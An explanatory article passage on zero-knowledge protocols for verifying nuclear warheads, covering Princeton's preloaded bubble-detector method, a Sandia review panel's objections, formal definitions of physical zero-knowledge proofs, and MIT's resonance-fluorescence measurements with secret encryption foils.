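If both items are genuine, the inspector gets a list of numbers scattered around 5,000, which a random-number generator could have produced. Philippe and colleagues base their secrecy claim on the argument that evidence the inspector could have produced alone cannot contain the host's secret. Cryptographers use the same argument for digital proofs.

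This is why the preload must be random too. If the detector were preloaded with exactly 3,500 counts every time, the pixel in the example would have a standard deviation of only about 39, while a pixel outside the warhead's outline, which needs no preload, would still have one of 71. An inspector who mapped the variation over many inspections would recover the image the preload was supposed to hide.

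The host can avoid this by preloading the detectors with the same kind of neutron source it uses in the inspection. For the pixel in the example, it exposes the bare detector to 70% of the full dose. The neutron count then varies randomly around 3,500, and the sum of the two random counts has the same spread at every pixel.

The host also has to know the figure of 1,500 accurately. If it relied on a single measurement of a genuine warhead, its estimate would typically be off by about 39, and it would build the same error into every preload for that pixel. One inspection would not expose the error, but the average of many might. The errors would also tend to be larger where more neutrons get through, so they would contain a faint trace of the image. Philippe and colleagues say the host can make this error as small as it likes by measuring genuine items many times.

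Until the exposure is over, the preloads are as sensitive as the warhead's design, because anyone who read them could subtract them from N_max. Glaser and colleagues therefore forbid the inspector any access to the detectors before the measurement and suggest hiding the detectors under opaque covers, such as black tape. Once the detectors have reached N_max, they contain no secret, so the inspector can read and test them, which is an advantage over an information barrier.

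The secrecy disappears if the items differ. Glaser and Goldston said in an interview that this deters cheating, and John Finney of University College London told Physics World it was a "nice twist".

The same feature would harm an honest host that misplaced an array. As one safeguard, Glaser and Goldston propose that the host divide the exposed detectors into two shares and examine its own share in private. If it finds nothing but N_max and noise, it lets the inspector read the other share. However, their slides let the host choose the division, and a host with a hoax would know which detectors to keep. The inspector would need some say in the division for this to be safe.

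### Why bubble detectors

The group chose superheated drop detectors, usually called bubble detectors. Each is a small vial of gel containing tiny droplets that stay liquid above their normal boiling point. When a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus in the detector, the recoil can make a droplet boil into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so someone can later photograph the vial and count them.

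The vial has no chip to alter and sends no signal that the inspector could intercept during the measurement. The bubbles can last for years in suitable storage, so a preload will survive until the inspection. The detectors also do not respond to gamma rays, and manufacturers can make them respond only to neutrons above a chosen energy. This helps exclude neutrons that have lost energy by bouncing off the room's walls. The inspector can check a detector at any time by exposing it to a calibrated neutron source.

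A bubble detector is simple, but it doesn't record when each neutron arrived, so it cannot be used to identify the bursts of neutrons that the AVNG used to estimate the mass of plutonium. It is also sensitive to temperature, which affects both how many bubbles form and the neutron energy at which they start to form.

The main alternative was a piece of metal such as zirconium. Fast neutrons turn some of its atoms into a radioactive isotope, and the isotope's gamma rays show how many neutrons struck the metal. In their paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop in May 2014, Philippe, Glaser and their co-authors say that such detectors can hold much larger counts and that nobody can see the preload by looking at them. But reading them could take hours or even days.

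Neither choice removes all electronics from the inspection. The neutron generator needs electronic controls, and a camera or light sensor may count the bubbles. The Princeton group considers this a much less serious problem because these devices never hold secret information. The inspector can study them in detail, and each side can bring its own equipment to read the vials.

### What the simulations found

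The group tested the protocol on a computer model of the British Test Object, a ball about 19 cm across with concentric rings of polystyrene, tungsten, aluminium, graphite and steel. Weapons laboratories use the object to calibrate imaging systems. It contains no nuclear material, so researchers can publish their results, but its 7.75 kg of tungsten makes it a reasonable stand-in for a heavy-metal weapon component. The simulations tracked each neutron from the generator through the object to the detectors.

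In the 2013 simulation, N_max was 1,000 and the hoax had lead rings in place of all the tungsten ones. Lead is less dense than tungsten and let more neutrons through, so the detectors behind it recorded too many, and the suspicious readings clustered together. Glaser and colleagues set several statistical tests to wrongly reject 5% of genuine items, then compared how many detectors the inspector would need to read with each. The average-squared-difference test missed fewer than 1% of the hoaxes with 60 to 65 detectors, while other tests needed up to 150.

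A false alarm rate of 5% would be awkward in a treaty, but inspectors would retest every item that failed. If the two tests are independent, a genuine item would fail both only once in 400 times, while this hoax would nearly always fail again. The hoax was easy to catch, though, because the host had replaced every tungsten ring. The 1% figure also covers only errors caused by random variation in the counts when the detectors hold preloads made for a genuine item. A host that tailors one array to its hoax still has an even chance of passing each round.

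For the *Nature* paper, Glaser and Goldston's slides give an N_max of 5,000 and detectors that respond only to neutrons above 10 MeV. One simulated hoax again had lead instead of tungsten. The other was much closer to the genuine object, with a 543 g, 36-degree segment of the outer tungsten ring removed. That segment made up 7% of the tungsten. According to Physics World, the group concluded that the method should detect both removal and replacement, even with relatively small doses of neutrons.

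The dose needed to detect a change depends heavily on how subtle the change is. The May 2014 workshop paper found that an N_max as low as 1,000 was enough to detect the removal or replacement of a large amount of material. If the host replaced only 7% of the tungsten with lead, the inspector might need an N_max of 32,000 to have a 95% chance of detecting it. That 95% is hard to judge because the paper does not say how many genuine items would fail at the same setting, and an inspector can always catch more hoaxes by rejecting more items overall. The researchers call their figures conservative because they left out the detectors they planned to place at the sides, which would pick up scattered neutrons and neutrons from fission.

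A larger N_max makes a hoax easier to detect. In the one-pixel example, the genuine item added 30% of N_max and the hoax 36%. With an N_max of 1,000, the difference is 60 counts, or about 1.9 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. At 5,000 it is 4.2 standard deviations, and at 32,000 it is 10.7, because the difference grows in proportion to N_max while the noise grows only with the square root of N_max. The inspector needs this extra precision to detect a missing segment in one ring, which affects few pixels. If a single vial cannot hold enough bubbles, the inspector can expose several in turn and add the counts. This takes longer and exposes the warhead to more neutrons, although Glaser and colleagues did not expect the limit on that exposure to be a significant constraint.

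These simulations support the claim that neutron images can reveal missing or substituted heavy metal. They are weaker evidence that the images would expose a hoax made from the wrong isotopes, because 14 MeV neutrons barely distinguish those from the right ones. The method still needs a reference warhead known to be genuine. The 2013 model also left out neutrons scattered back from the walls and assumed that every exposure delivered the right dose.

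In a real inspection, the source would have to deliver the same dose to every item, and the detectors would have to respond the same way during the preload and the inspection. Old and new bubbles would also have to look alike. Otherwise, an inspector could count the new ones, about 1,500 in the example, and learn the secret. "Can we distinguish a fresh bubble from a pre-loaded bubble?" Glaser asked in 2014, as his group prepared to test this in the laboratory.

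## Objections, formal definitions and the first experiment, 2014 to 2016

On 3 September 2014, ten weeks after the protocol appeared in *Nature*, a panel of specialists in radiation detectors, cryptography and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque to look for problems with it. One member, Duncan MacArthur of Los Alamos, had already taken part in a mock attack that the protocol's inventors had organised. Marleau and colleagues, who wrote up the panel's conclusions, liked the approach more than their list of objections might suggest, but thought the comparison with cryptography broke down quickly.

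The panel treated the inspector's late, random choice of detectors and the preload as separate ideas, though the *Nature* paper had presented them as one. The random choice was the part that most resembled a cryptographic proof. The panel thought it would be useful with any sufficiently sensitive detector and would make authenticating the equipment less important. The preload looked more like ordinary template matching, because it is an inverted reference measurement. Most of the panel's objections concerned the preload or the reference item it was based on.

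### Vouching for the reference warhead

Matching items could all be identical fakes, so the panel saw no way to avoid including a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. It noted that the protocol's inventors had said little about where such a warhead would come from.

The reference warhead also has to be present at every inspection. The random assignment shows only that the items in the room match one another, so it cannot connect them with a warhead that inspectors saw five years ago. A system like TRIS stores a measurement of the reference warhead and does not need the warhead again. The protocol's advantage is that nobody has to store a secret template between inspections.

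Marleau and colleagues asked whether a similar protocol could let inspectors compare an item with the reference as it was when the treaty began. They thought such a protocol would make the approach dramatically more feasible, and said that proving it impossible would also be useful.

The usual plan is to take the first reference warhead from a deployed missile, but a suspicious treaty partner could argue that the host had put a fake there for that purpose. The panel suggested that the inspector pick several warheads from a large missile field and use the protocol to show that they all match. Suppose the host has put identical dummies on 25 of 50 missiles. If the inspector picks five at random, all five will be dummies only about 2.5% of the time, and any mixture of dummies and real warheads will fail to match. To be confident of fooling the inspector, the host would have to disarm most of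 the field. This makes it much harder to get a false reference accepted, though a host willing to disarm that many missiles could still do it.

### What a failed test reveals

The protocol's inventors had argued that the loss of secrecy after a failed test would deter cheating. The panel worried more about honest hosts who make mistakes. If the image is not flat, the inspector learns something about the preload, which is a negative of the warhead. Forbidding the inspector to keep the results would not help much, because specialists generally treat showing an inspector secret information as equivalent to handing it over.

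Misalignment can cause this. If a genuine warhead sits slightly to one side of where the host expected, each boundary inside it appears in the image as a line, with too many counts on one side and too few on the other. A bubble detector could reveal even a shift smaller than its own width, because the position of each bubble within the vial may carry information.

Smaller errors could gradually reveal the design. Suppose a slight misalignment adds 10 counts at one pixel in every inspection, with N_max at 5,000. The random variation is about 71 counts, so nobody would notice the error in a single test. After 1,000 tests, the inspector could average the readings, which would reduce the random variation to about 2.2 counts and make the error easily detectable. Marleau and colleagues warned that this could happen even if every test gave a proper pass.

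A wrong dose of neutrons would have a similar effect. At one pixel behind the warhead, for example, a genuine item might add 1,500 counts to a preload of 3,500, while at another pixel, outside the warhead's outline, the beam adds all 5,000. If the generator delivers 10% too few neutrons, the first pixel totals 4,850 and the second 4,500. The shortfall at each pixel is a tenth of what the object lets through at the full dose, so together the readings form a faint picture of the warhead. If the generator fails to fire at all, the detectors show the entire preload.

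The inspector may have a good reason to want a failed test, because equipment that has only given passes might be unable to give a fail. The panel pointed out that all the preloads could be flat and all the containers empty, and it suggested letting the inspector bring an object that ought to fail. But an inspector who knows how many neutrons that object lets through can subtract this from the total at each pixel to get the preload, then use the preload to work out the warhead's image. The panel left open how to run such a test without revealing secrets.

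### Pooling the pixels, and what it costs

The panel's main remedy was to hide the detectors' positions from the inspector. After the exposure, the host would tip all the detectors into a box, and the inspector would count the bubbles in each one. Every detector should read N_max, so the inspector could check them in any order, and a misaligned warhead would no longer produce a picture of its edges. Glaser and his co-authors had suggested shuffling the detectors for much the same reason.

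As with shuffling, the inspector could no longer see whether suspicious readings clustered. The panel also asked whether an abnormal spread of counts could reveal secrets even without positions. The example of the wrong dose suggests that it could, because a list with many readings near 4,500 and many near 4,850 would show roughly what share of the image lies behind each amount of metal, though not where.

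To check the dose, Marleau and colleagues suggested monitoring the source with a separate detector, or letting the host check a sample of the exposed detectors before the inspector sees any. The panel recognised that the second suggestion would weaken the inspector's random choice, because a host could hold back results that reveal a hoax. The panel also thought the host could protect itself by keeping the detectors and results, so that the inspector could not collect small errors over the years. But this would limit the inspector's freedom to test the equipment afterwards, one of the attractions of bubble detectors.

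### Repeated tests and honest failures

Two parties using computers can complete the exchange of square roots described earlier in a few seconds and repeat it as often as they like. The panel expected each warhead measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours, plus the time to prepare the preload. Using several sets of equipment in parallel would help but cost more, and even then the panel could not imagine many more than tens of measurements per object.

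Repeating the test also makes a genuine warhead more likely to fail at least once by chance, because radiation counts vary. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of genuine items, a genuine warhead that goes through ten tests has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Digital proofs avoid this problem. In the square-root exchange, an honest host always gives the right answer, so one wrong answer proves that the host is cheating. In a warhead inspection, the host and inspector have to agree beforehand what to do about a failed test, which could lead to an accusation of cheating and may already have revealed information.

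The panel also doubted that real governments would behave like the two parties in a cryptography textbook, where one tries to convince and the other doubts. A host might fail a test on purpose to keep others uncertain. The panel cited Saddam Hussein, who said he had wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons.

Other countries might also want evidence that the host and the inspector were not colluding, which a zero-knowledge proof is bad at providing. The proof convinces the inspector because the inspector made the random choices, but an outsider who sees only the record cannot tell whether somebody invented it. The same is true of the flat image, since anyone with a random-number generator can produce one. A treaty with many members would need another way to share confidence, such as having inspectors from several countries make the choices together.

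### Defining zero-knowledge for physical objects

The panel concluded that the warhead protocol was not exactly zero-knowledge in the cryptographers' sense. That summer, *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) proposed a formal definition for proofs about objects.

The formal definition of zero-knowledge compares the real protocol, carried out by the host and inspector, with an imaginary one in which the host gives the object to a referee whom both sides trust. The referee measures the object and announces only whether the claim is true. The real protocol is zero-knowledge if someone who has heard only the referee's answer could fabricate everything the inspector sees in it, so well that no outside observer could tell the difference. This must hold for any strategy a dishonest inspector might use within the permitted actions.

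The host in a digital proof usually has an advantage because it knows something, such as the factors of a large number, while the host in a warhead inspection has one because it has access to the warhead. An inspector who opened the container could learn the secret without any calculation, and no one can prove mathematically that the container will stay shut. Fisch and colleagues therefore divide a protocol into a logical layer, which mathematicians can analyse, and a physical layer, which depends on assumptions about equipment and people.

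To analyse a sealed bin of marbles, for example, they replace it with an imaginary clerk who records the number of marbles and tells only the owner. Breaking the seal becomes a command to the clerk, who then reveals the number but also publicly identifies whoever gave the command. The protocol is provably secure if real bins and seals behave like the clerk. The proof covers only inspectors who want to avoid being caught, because an inspector who doesn't care can always break the seal.

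Digital zero-knowledge proofs commonly rest on the assumption that some calculation is too hard, such as factoring a very large number. The warhead protocol rests on several physical assumptions instead:

- The covers hide the preloads until the exposure is over.
- The source delivers the agreed dose.
- Two significantly different objects cannot produce the same images from every direction and at every neutron energy that the inspector may choose.
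- Anything that either side does outside the agreed procedure is either noticeable or irrelevant.

The last assumption is broad, and Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that it is not mathematical. In their simple example of what can go wrong, a host uses litmus paper to show that a solution is acidic without revealing how acidic it is. The inspector first tries the paper on known solutions. After the test, someone must destroy the paper, otherwise the inspector could analyse the traces of the solution left on it.

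Bubble detectors may have a similar weakness. In their 2016 paper, Philippe and colleagues assume that the inspector can count the bubbles but cannot measure the radioactivity that neutrons have induced in the detectors. They do not explain why this matters, but induced radioactivity fades with time, so it might show how much of the exposure came from the earlier preload. If so, an inspector who took a detector home might recover the secret even though the bubble count did not reveal it.

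Physical objects also have some advantages. Fisch and colleagues use a strict framework in which a protocol must stay secure when it is combined with other protocols. In that framework, a sealed container that both sides can watch is enough to make a commitment, while digital commitment is impossible without some trusted arrangement beforehand.

### How much the marbles leaked

With a formal definition, Fisch and colleagues could measure the small leak that comes from drawing the 2012 protocol's secret starting numbers from a limited range. If a cup holds at most n marbles and the host adds a random number of marbles between 0 and N − 1, the leak is at most n/N. If n is 100 and N is 10,000, that limit is 1%, but the leak accumulates if the inspector repeats the test.

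Fisch and colleagues removed the leak by having the host prepare two pairs of bins for each secret number r. Each bin in the first pair holds r marbles, and each bin in the second pair holds r + N. The host uses the first pair if x + r is at least N and the second pair otherwise, then destroys the unused pair.

Suppose N is 100 and each cup holds 37 marbles. If r is 80, the total with the first pair is 117, so the host uses that pair. If r is 20, the first pair would give only 57, so the host uses the second and the total is 157. Every total from 100 to 199 is equally likely, whatever the cups hold. To prevent cheating, the host prepares k sets of bins. The inspector opens all but one set, then decides at random which cup goes with which remaining bin. A cheating host passes with probability at most 1/(2k), or 5% with ten sets.

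This is perfect for marbles but harder to use with neutrons. The host must either know in advance exactly how many neutrons each detector will record or handle the detectors after the exposure, when it could tamper with them. Two identical warheads will also give slightly different counts, so the inspector has to tolerate a small difference. Fisch and colleagues concede that the inspector would then see how large the difference is, and with neutrons even that would reveal information. If each warhead adds an average of 1,500 counts, the two totals will typically differ by about 55, and the typical difference reveals the 1,500. The fixed total and random preload avoid this problem.

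### A definition that allows for noise

The 2015 protocol paper by Philippe and colleagues gave a simpler definition that is better suited to noisy measurements. Suppose the host wants to prove that an object contains a sphere of plutonium without revealing its radius. The proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if the inspector's readings follow exactly the same probability distribution for every possible radius. It is statistically zero-knowledge if the distributions are too similar to tell apart.

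Real inspections need the weaker definition, because two warheads built from the same blueprint are never exactly alike. If one adds 1,500 counts at a pixel and the next adds 1,505, their totals average 5,000 and 5,005, which are too close to tell apart in one test. An inspector who collected enough readings could tell them apart, so the panel's worry about slow leaks applies to this definition too.

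An information barrier that both sides trusted would also satisfy the definition, because its green light looks the same for every genuine warhead. According to Philippe and colleagues, an information barrier has a very simple output but needs complicated equipment, while the bubble detectors are simple but produce a long list of numbers, which must itself be free of secrets.

They also suggested a single-use barrier. The inspector supplies it, and the host takes charge of it in the inspector's presence, measures the warhead and commits to the result. The host keeps the barrier and can take it apart or destroy it to look for hidden functions, then tells the inspector the result once satisfied. If the barrier works inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals and can show only pass or fail, the inspector has very little room to smuggle out a secret. A rigged barrier could still use its sequence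 of passes and fails to answer a question that the host had not agreed to. *Secure Physical Computation using Disposable Circuits* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2015) developed the underlying idea for more general calculations on physical inputs.

### Aluminium, steel and seven bubble detectors

Meanwhile, the Princeton group had built the apparatus. Sébastien Philippe, the graduate student who led the work, called it "the first experimental demonstration of a physical zero-knowledge proof" in the university's announcement of the results (Princeton University, 2016).

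The test objects were patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a black aluminium hood that stood in for a warhead's container. An inch of steel blocks 44% of 14 MeV neutrons and an inch of aluminium blocks 27%, so the pattern of cubes affected how many neutrons got through at each point. A generator inside a thick plastic cylinder sent neutrons through a slot towards the cubes. Seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind the cubes, about 110 cm from the source, so the image was a single line of seven pixels.

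Counting the bubbles was the main difficulty. The researchers photographed each vial, and bubbles in front hid some of those behind, so the count fell further below the true number as the vial filled with bubbles. *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2015) reports an early run in which N_max was only 154 for this reason. The researchers detected three crude hoaxes in that run, but single tests did not always give a clear result for a subtler hoax, in which aluminium replaced a steel cube, so they had to average five tests.

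For the 2016 paper, the researchers limited each exposure to about 120 bubbles, corrected for hidden bubbles, and added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, for a total N_max of 1,191. They also had to correct for detector sensitivity, which varied by 3.7%. At 1,191 bubbles that is about 44 counts, more than the random variation of about 35, so the image would not have been flat without the correction.

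Acting as the host, the researchers measured the reference item ten times and preloaded the detectors to match. They then tested one valid item and four hoaxes, all with preloads made for the reference item. To judge each result, they calculated

T = Σ (Nᵢ − N_max)² / (2N_max + N_ref,i),

where Nᵢ is the final count at detector i and N_ref,i is the number of counts that the reference item adds there. The denominator is the variance they expected for a valid item. It includes the randomness of the preload and of the exposure, which together come to N_max. The rest comes from measuring the bare detectors, which adds another N_max, and from measuring the reference item, which adds N_ref,i.

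With seven detectors, T should be around 7 for a valid item. The P value is the probability that a valid item would score at least as high by chance.

| Item under the hood | T | P |
|---|---|---|
| Valid item, same pattern as the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Hoax: pattern swapped from left to right | 453.35 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Hoax: one steel cube added | 132.72 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Hoax: one steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
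| Hoax: one steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The valid item's result was ordinary, since nearly half of all valid items would score higher. The first three hoaxes were clearly distinguishable from valid items. The last was less clear, because a valid item would score that badly about once in 77 tests. An inspector who rejected items with P below 0.05 would have caught this hoax, but one who rejected only those with P below 0.01 would have accepted it. Philippe and colleagues call it an acceptable detection, depending on what the two sides agree, but suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for a result of this size.

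The result for the valid item is good evidence that preloading works, at least for seven pixels and metal cubes, but weaker evidence of secrecy. The formula for T contains N_ref,i, the secret that the protocol is supposed to hide, so a real inspector could not have calculated T. The extra noise could also leak information. For the valid item, the researchers predicted an average variance of 2,964. Subtracting twice 1,191 leaves 582, which reveals that the reference item let through about half the neutrons on average.

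The researchers knew about this leak, which the host can reduce by measuring genuine items many more times. More measurements of the bare detectors would also shrink the calibration error. Only the ordinary Poisson variation around N_max would then remain, and the typical error would fall from about 54 counts to about 35, making the subtle hoax easier to catch as well. To check that the detectors behaved as the theory requires, the researchers resampled their data 1,000 times and found that the variance was close to the mean number of bubbles. The experiment showed that each part of the method could work, but ten measurements of the reference item were too few to keep secret information out of the noise.

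### How often a cheating host would escape

The Sandia panel had raised the case of a host presenting ten items, including the reference, with ten preloads that the inspector could assign in any order. It asked how quickly the inspector would become confident, and whether a cheating host would do better with one fake or several. Philippe and colleagues answered in their 2016 paper with an upper limit on the host's chance of escaping detection.

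Suppose there are n items, of which one is the genuine reference and s are hoaxes. The host also makes some preloads to fit the hoaxes. Let b be the highest probability that a mismatch between an item and its preload passes because of random variation in the counts.

If the number of hoax preloads differs from the number of hoaxes, at least one item must get the wrong kind of preload, however the inspector assigns them. The host then escapes with a probability of at most b. It does better if it makes exactly s hoax preloads, because the inspector might happen to assign all of them to the hoaxes. There are C(n, s) ways to choose s items out of n, and only one of them is right for the host, so the probability of a perfect match is 1/C(n, s). In every other case there is a mismatch, which passes with a probability of at most b. The total is at most

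1/C(n, s) + b(1 − 1/C(n, s)).

The host wants C(n, s) to be as small as possible. As in the earlier example with 26 negatives, it does best with either one hoax or n − 1 hoaxes, both of which make C(n, s) equal to n. The limit is therefore

1/n + b(1 − 1/n).

With n = 10 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the host escapes detection at most 19% of the time. With two hoaxes, C(10, 2) is 45 and the limit falls to 12%. The host will prefer nine hoaxes to one because it gains much more from nine at the same risk.

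The 19% figure overstates the host's chance of passing off a hoax. If a hoax gets a preload made for a genuine item, some genuine item must get the preload made for the hoax, so there are at least two mismatches. If each passes independently with a probability of 0.1, both pass only 1% of the time, and the host's overall chance is closer to 11%. Even at 19% per round, the chance falls below 4% after two rounds and below 1% after three, because the inspector makes a new random assignment each time.

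Repetition works only if a cheating host is less likely to pass than an honest one. Philippe and colleagues write this condition as 1/n + b(1 − 1/n) < 1 − a, where a is the probability that a genuine item fails. With two items and a false alarm rate of 5%, b must be below 0.9, and the inspector needs more rounds as b approaches that limit.

The value of 0.1 for b was an illustration, and the experiment suggests that b could be much higher for a subtle hoax. If 17.88 is a typical score for the hoax with one aluminium cube, an inspector who rejected items below P = 0.05 would miss it about a third of the time. With ten items, the limit would then be about 40%. More neutrons would reduce b but lengthen each test, which already needed about 40 minutes of exposure at an N_max of 1,191.

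### Which objections remained

The calculation gave a good answer to the panel's complaint about repetition, as long as there are many warheads of the same type. If mismatches never passed by chance, one round of ten exposures would catch a single hoax nine times out of ten. Comparing each of the nine items separately with the reference would take four rounds of coin tosses, or 72 exposures in all, to do as well. Faster measurements also looked possible, because the detectors formed a bubble for only about one neutron in 2,500 and Philippe and colleagues planned to use detectors up to 25 times as sensitive. They would need a better way to count thousands of bubbles, and were considering video of a rotating vial, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging, and measuring how much the gel expands.

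The group also partly addressed the concern about the dose by monitoring the source with a separate neutron counter during the experiment. In the proposed inspection, each side would bring its own counter. This should prevent gross errors, but the small, repeated errors that worried the panel are harder to rule out. The 2015 run had shown some day-to-day variation that the researchers could not yet explain.

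None of the five scenarios tested misalignment, in which a genuine item is slightly out of place. The cubes sat on a table built for optical experiments, on a stand that could position them to within about 10 micrometres. A heavy warhead inside a sealed container would be much harder to position so precisely.

The experiment confirmed the panel's fear about failed tests, because the readings for the hoaxes departed from N_max in recognisable patterns. The same would happen if an honest host made a serious mistake. The 2015 protocol paper had suggested that the host could commit to the results and check for such mistakes before revealing them, but this is open to the panel's objection that a cheating host could use the same privilege to hide a failure. No one had found a safe way to show the inspector that the equipment could reject a false item, either.

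Peter Marleau, the lead author of the panel's report, later developed an alternative called CONFIDANTE, a neutron imager based on the same zero-knowledge principle. Sandia National Laboratories introduced it in *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reported successful tests with both matching and non-matching objects and presented procedures to increase confidence in the result.

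The most basic objection, the need for a genuine reference warhead, had not been resolved since the panel considered it. Philippe and colleagues state that their protocol requires at least one, but they made it easier to guard by letting the host prepare the preloads from measurements of other warheads of the same type. The reference can then stay under seal until the inspection. If those other warheads are fakes, the preloads will not match the reference.

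The experiment also did not show whether the method would work on nuclear material. A steel cube differs from an aluminium one far more than weapons-grade plutonium differs from reactor-grade plutonium, and the group was already looking for lower-energy neutrons that could distinguish isotopes.

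## Isotope-specific measurements and physical encryption, 2016 to 2019

The Princeton detectors could distinguish steel from aluminium, but the isotopes of plutonium and uranium block 14 MeV neutrons almost equally. An isotopic hoax made of reactor-grade plutonium or depleted uranium (the mostly uranium-238 residue of enrichment) would therefore give nearly the same image as a genuine warhead. Vavrek and colleagues at MIT concluded that fast-neutron images cannot on their own distinguish weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes.

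The Princeton group's answer was to test at more than one neutron energy. In the 2016 version of its protocol, the inspector chooses the beam's energy as well as its direction. Philippe and colleagues suggest energies at which isotopes differ in how readily they undergo fission, or at which one of them absorbs neutrons unusually strongly. The inspector could also choose a beam with too little energy to form bubbles in the detectors. Fission releases more energetic neutrons, so the detectors would respond mainly to fissions inside the object, whose number depends on its isotopes. This approach is good in principle, but the 2016 experiment did not test it, because it used only 14 MeV neutrons and metals that do not undergo fission.

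The MIT group instead measured a process that differs sharply from one isotope to the next. Such a measurement reveals more about a warhead, so the host masks the result with a layer of material whose composition only the host knows. The group calls this masking physical encryption.

### How nuclear resonance fluorescence works

A nucleus can hold only certain amounts of energy, called levels. It can absorb a gamma-ray photon with the right energy to lift it from one level to another, and then emit a photon as it drops back. This process is called nuclear resonance fluorescence. Each isotope has its own set of these energies, or lines. Uranium-238, for example, has strong lines at 2.176, 2.209 and 2.245 MeV, and aluminium has one at 2.212 MeV, while lead has none below 2.3 MeV.

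The measurement starts with a beam of photons that covers a broad range of energies. As the beam passes through the object, any uranium-238 inside removes photons at the uranium lines, leaving a narrow notch in the spectrum at each line. The more uranium the object contains, the deeper the notches.

A detector in the beam could not resolve these notches, because each is only about 1 electronvolt wide and even a good germanium detector blurs photon energies by about a thousand times as much. The MIT method therefore uses a foil that contains the same isotopes as the object and sits behind it. The uranium in the foil responds only to photons at the uranium lines, so the photons it emits show how many photons at those energies got through the object. Detectors off to the side, shielded from the object by thick lead, record what comes out of the foil. The count at the uranium lines falls with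 more uranium in the object and rises with more in the foil.

The foil also encrypts the measurement, because the host keeps the foil's thickness secret and the inspector sees a spectrum that depends on both the object and the foil. According to Danagoulian's slides, *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, the host supplies the foil, the inspector supplies the detectors and electronics for the host to check, and both sides guard the reference item.

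### Two unknowns and one count

Suppose the beam carries a million photons at one uranium line. The object lets through a fraction t of them, and the foil and detectors turn a fraction f of those into counts. The inspector records

count = 1,000,000 × t × f.

If the reference item lets through 60% and f is 0.001, the count is 600. An object that lets through 30% would give the same count if f were 0.002. The inspector does not know f, so they cannot work out t from the count.

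The inspector can still compare two objects if the foil stays the same. A genuine candidate would give about 600 again. A hoax with less uranium might let through 90% and give 900, a difference of 300, which is nearly eight times what random variation would typically produce. The foil doesn't affect the comparison, because the ratio of the two results is 1.5 whatever f is.

The comparison fails if the host can change the foil between measurements. A host with that hoax could bring the count back to 600 by switching to a foil two-thirds as effective. Vavrek and colleagues suggest keeping the foil under joint custody to prevent this. The inspector can also check that the expected lines appear in the spectrum, which confirms that the foil contains the right isotopes without revealing how much of each.

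To catch geometric hoaxes, the inspector asks for measurements from several randomly chosen directions, and the host provides a new foil for each. If the host reused the same foil and the count fell from 600 to 450 when the object was turned, the inspector would learn that the object lets through three-quarters as much radiation from the second direction as from the first. Several such ratios would begin to reveal the object's shape.

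### From simulation to depleted uranium

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed this method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) and said it could check an object "to arbitrary precision" without revealing its structure or composition. MIT News reported that, in simulations of a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements caught a standard set of hoaxes with more than 99.9% probability. In Danagoulian's slides, replacing weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the strongest line by 107 standard deviations. Replacing it with fuel-grade plutonium, which has more plutonium-240, changed the line by 14.6 standard deviations. This swap was harder to detect but still obvious.

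R. Scott Kemp, who led the work, called it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system" in a tweet quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. He told MIT News that the group had mathematically described every object that could pass as genuine, then designed the protocol so that the only objects that could still pass were harder to make than a real warhead. If that holds, it is stronger evidence than a list of failed hoaxes. However, the claim concerns the calculated behaviour of an ideal measurement, and it assumes that the foil, detectors and reference warhead are what they should be.

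Vavrek and colleagues carried out the first version of the measurement at MIT and published the results in 2018. They fired electrons at a gold foil backed by copper, which produced photons with energies up to 2.52 MeV. The beam passed through a stand-in for a warhead and then into the encryption foil, made of 3.18 mm of depleted uranium and 63.5 mm of aluminium. Three germanium detectors recorded the spectrum.

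The reference item was 3.18 mm of depleted uranium between two layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. In the hoax, 5.29 mm of lead replaced the uranium. The researchers chose that thickness to match the uranium's mass per square centimetre to within 1%, which makes the hoax a much better test of the method than lead of arbitrary thickness. They also built a reference item with twice as much uranium and two hoaxes of it, one with lead in place of all the uranium and one with lead in place of half. They measured the first reference item and its hoax twice each and the other three targets once each, for seven measurements in all.

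For each target, they added up the rates in six uranium lines to get a total T, then calculated a discrepancy score:

ν = (T_candidate − T_reference) / √(δ_candidate² + δ_reference²),

where each δ is the uncertainty in the corresponding total. A genuine item should score close to zero, and a large positive score means that uranium is missing. The researchers calculated the same score for aluminium, which should not have changed.

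| Candidate | Uranium score | Aluminium score |
|---|---|---|
| Lead hoax, first measurement | 7.9 | −0.05 |
| Reference item, measured again the next day | 1.7 | 0.76 |
| Lead hoax, second measurement | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| Thicker hoax, all lead | 10.7 | 0.25 |
| Thicker hoax, half lead | 4.6 | 1.9 |

With an alarm threshold of 3, the test rejects all the hoaxes and accepts the genuine item. Random variation alone would push a genuine item's score past 3, in either direction, about once in 370 tests. Vavrek and colleagues also mention a threshold of 5 for treaties that require very few false accusations, but the half-lead hoax would have passed at that setting. A longer measurement would raise that hoax's score.

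The rest of the spectrum supports the group's criticism of ordinary imaging. Between 1 and 2 MeV, where the signal does not depend on resonances, the thicker reference item and its all-lead hoax differed by only 5%, and other pairs measured on the same day differed by 2%. Vavrek and colleagues infer that X-ray imaging or similar methods would probably miss a hoax matched in this way.

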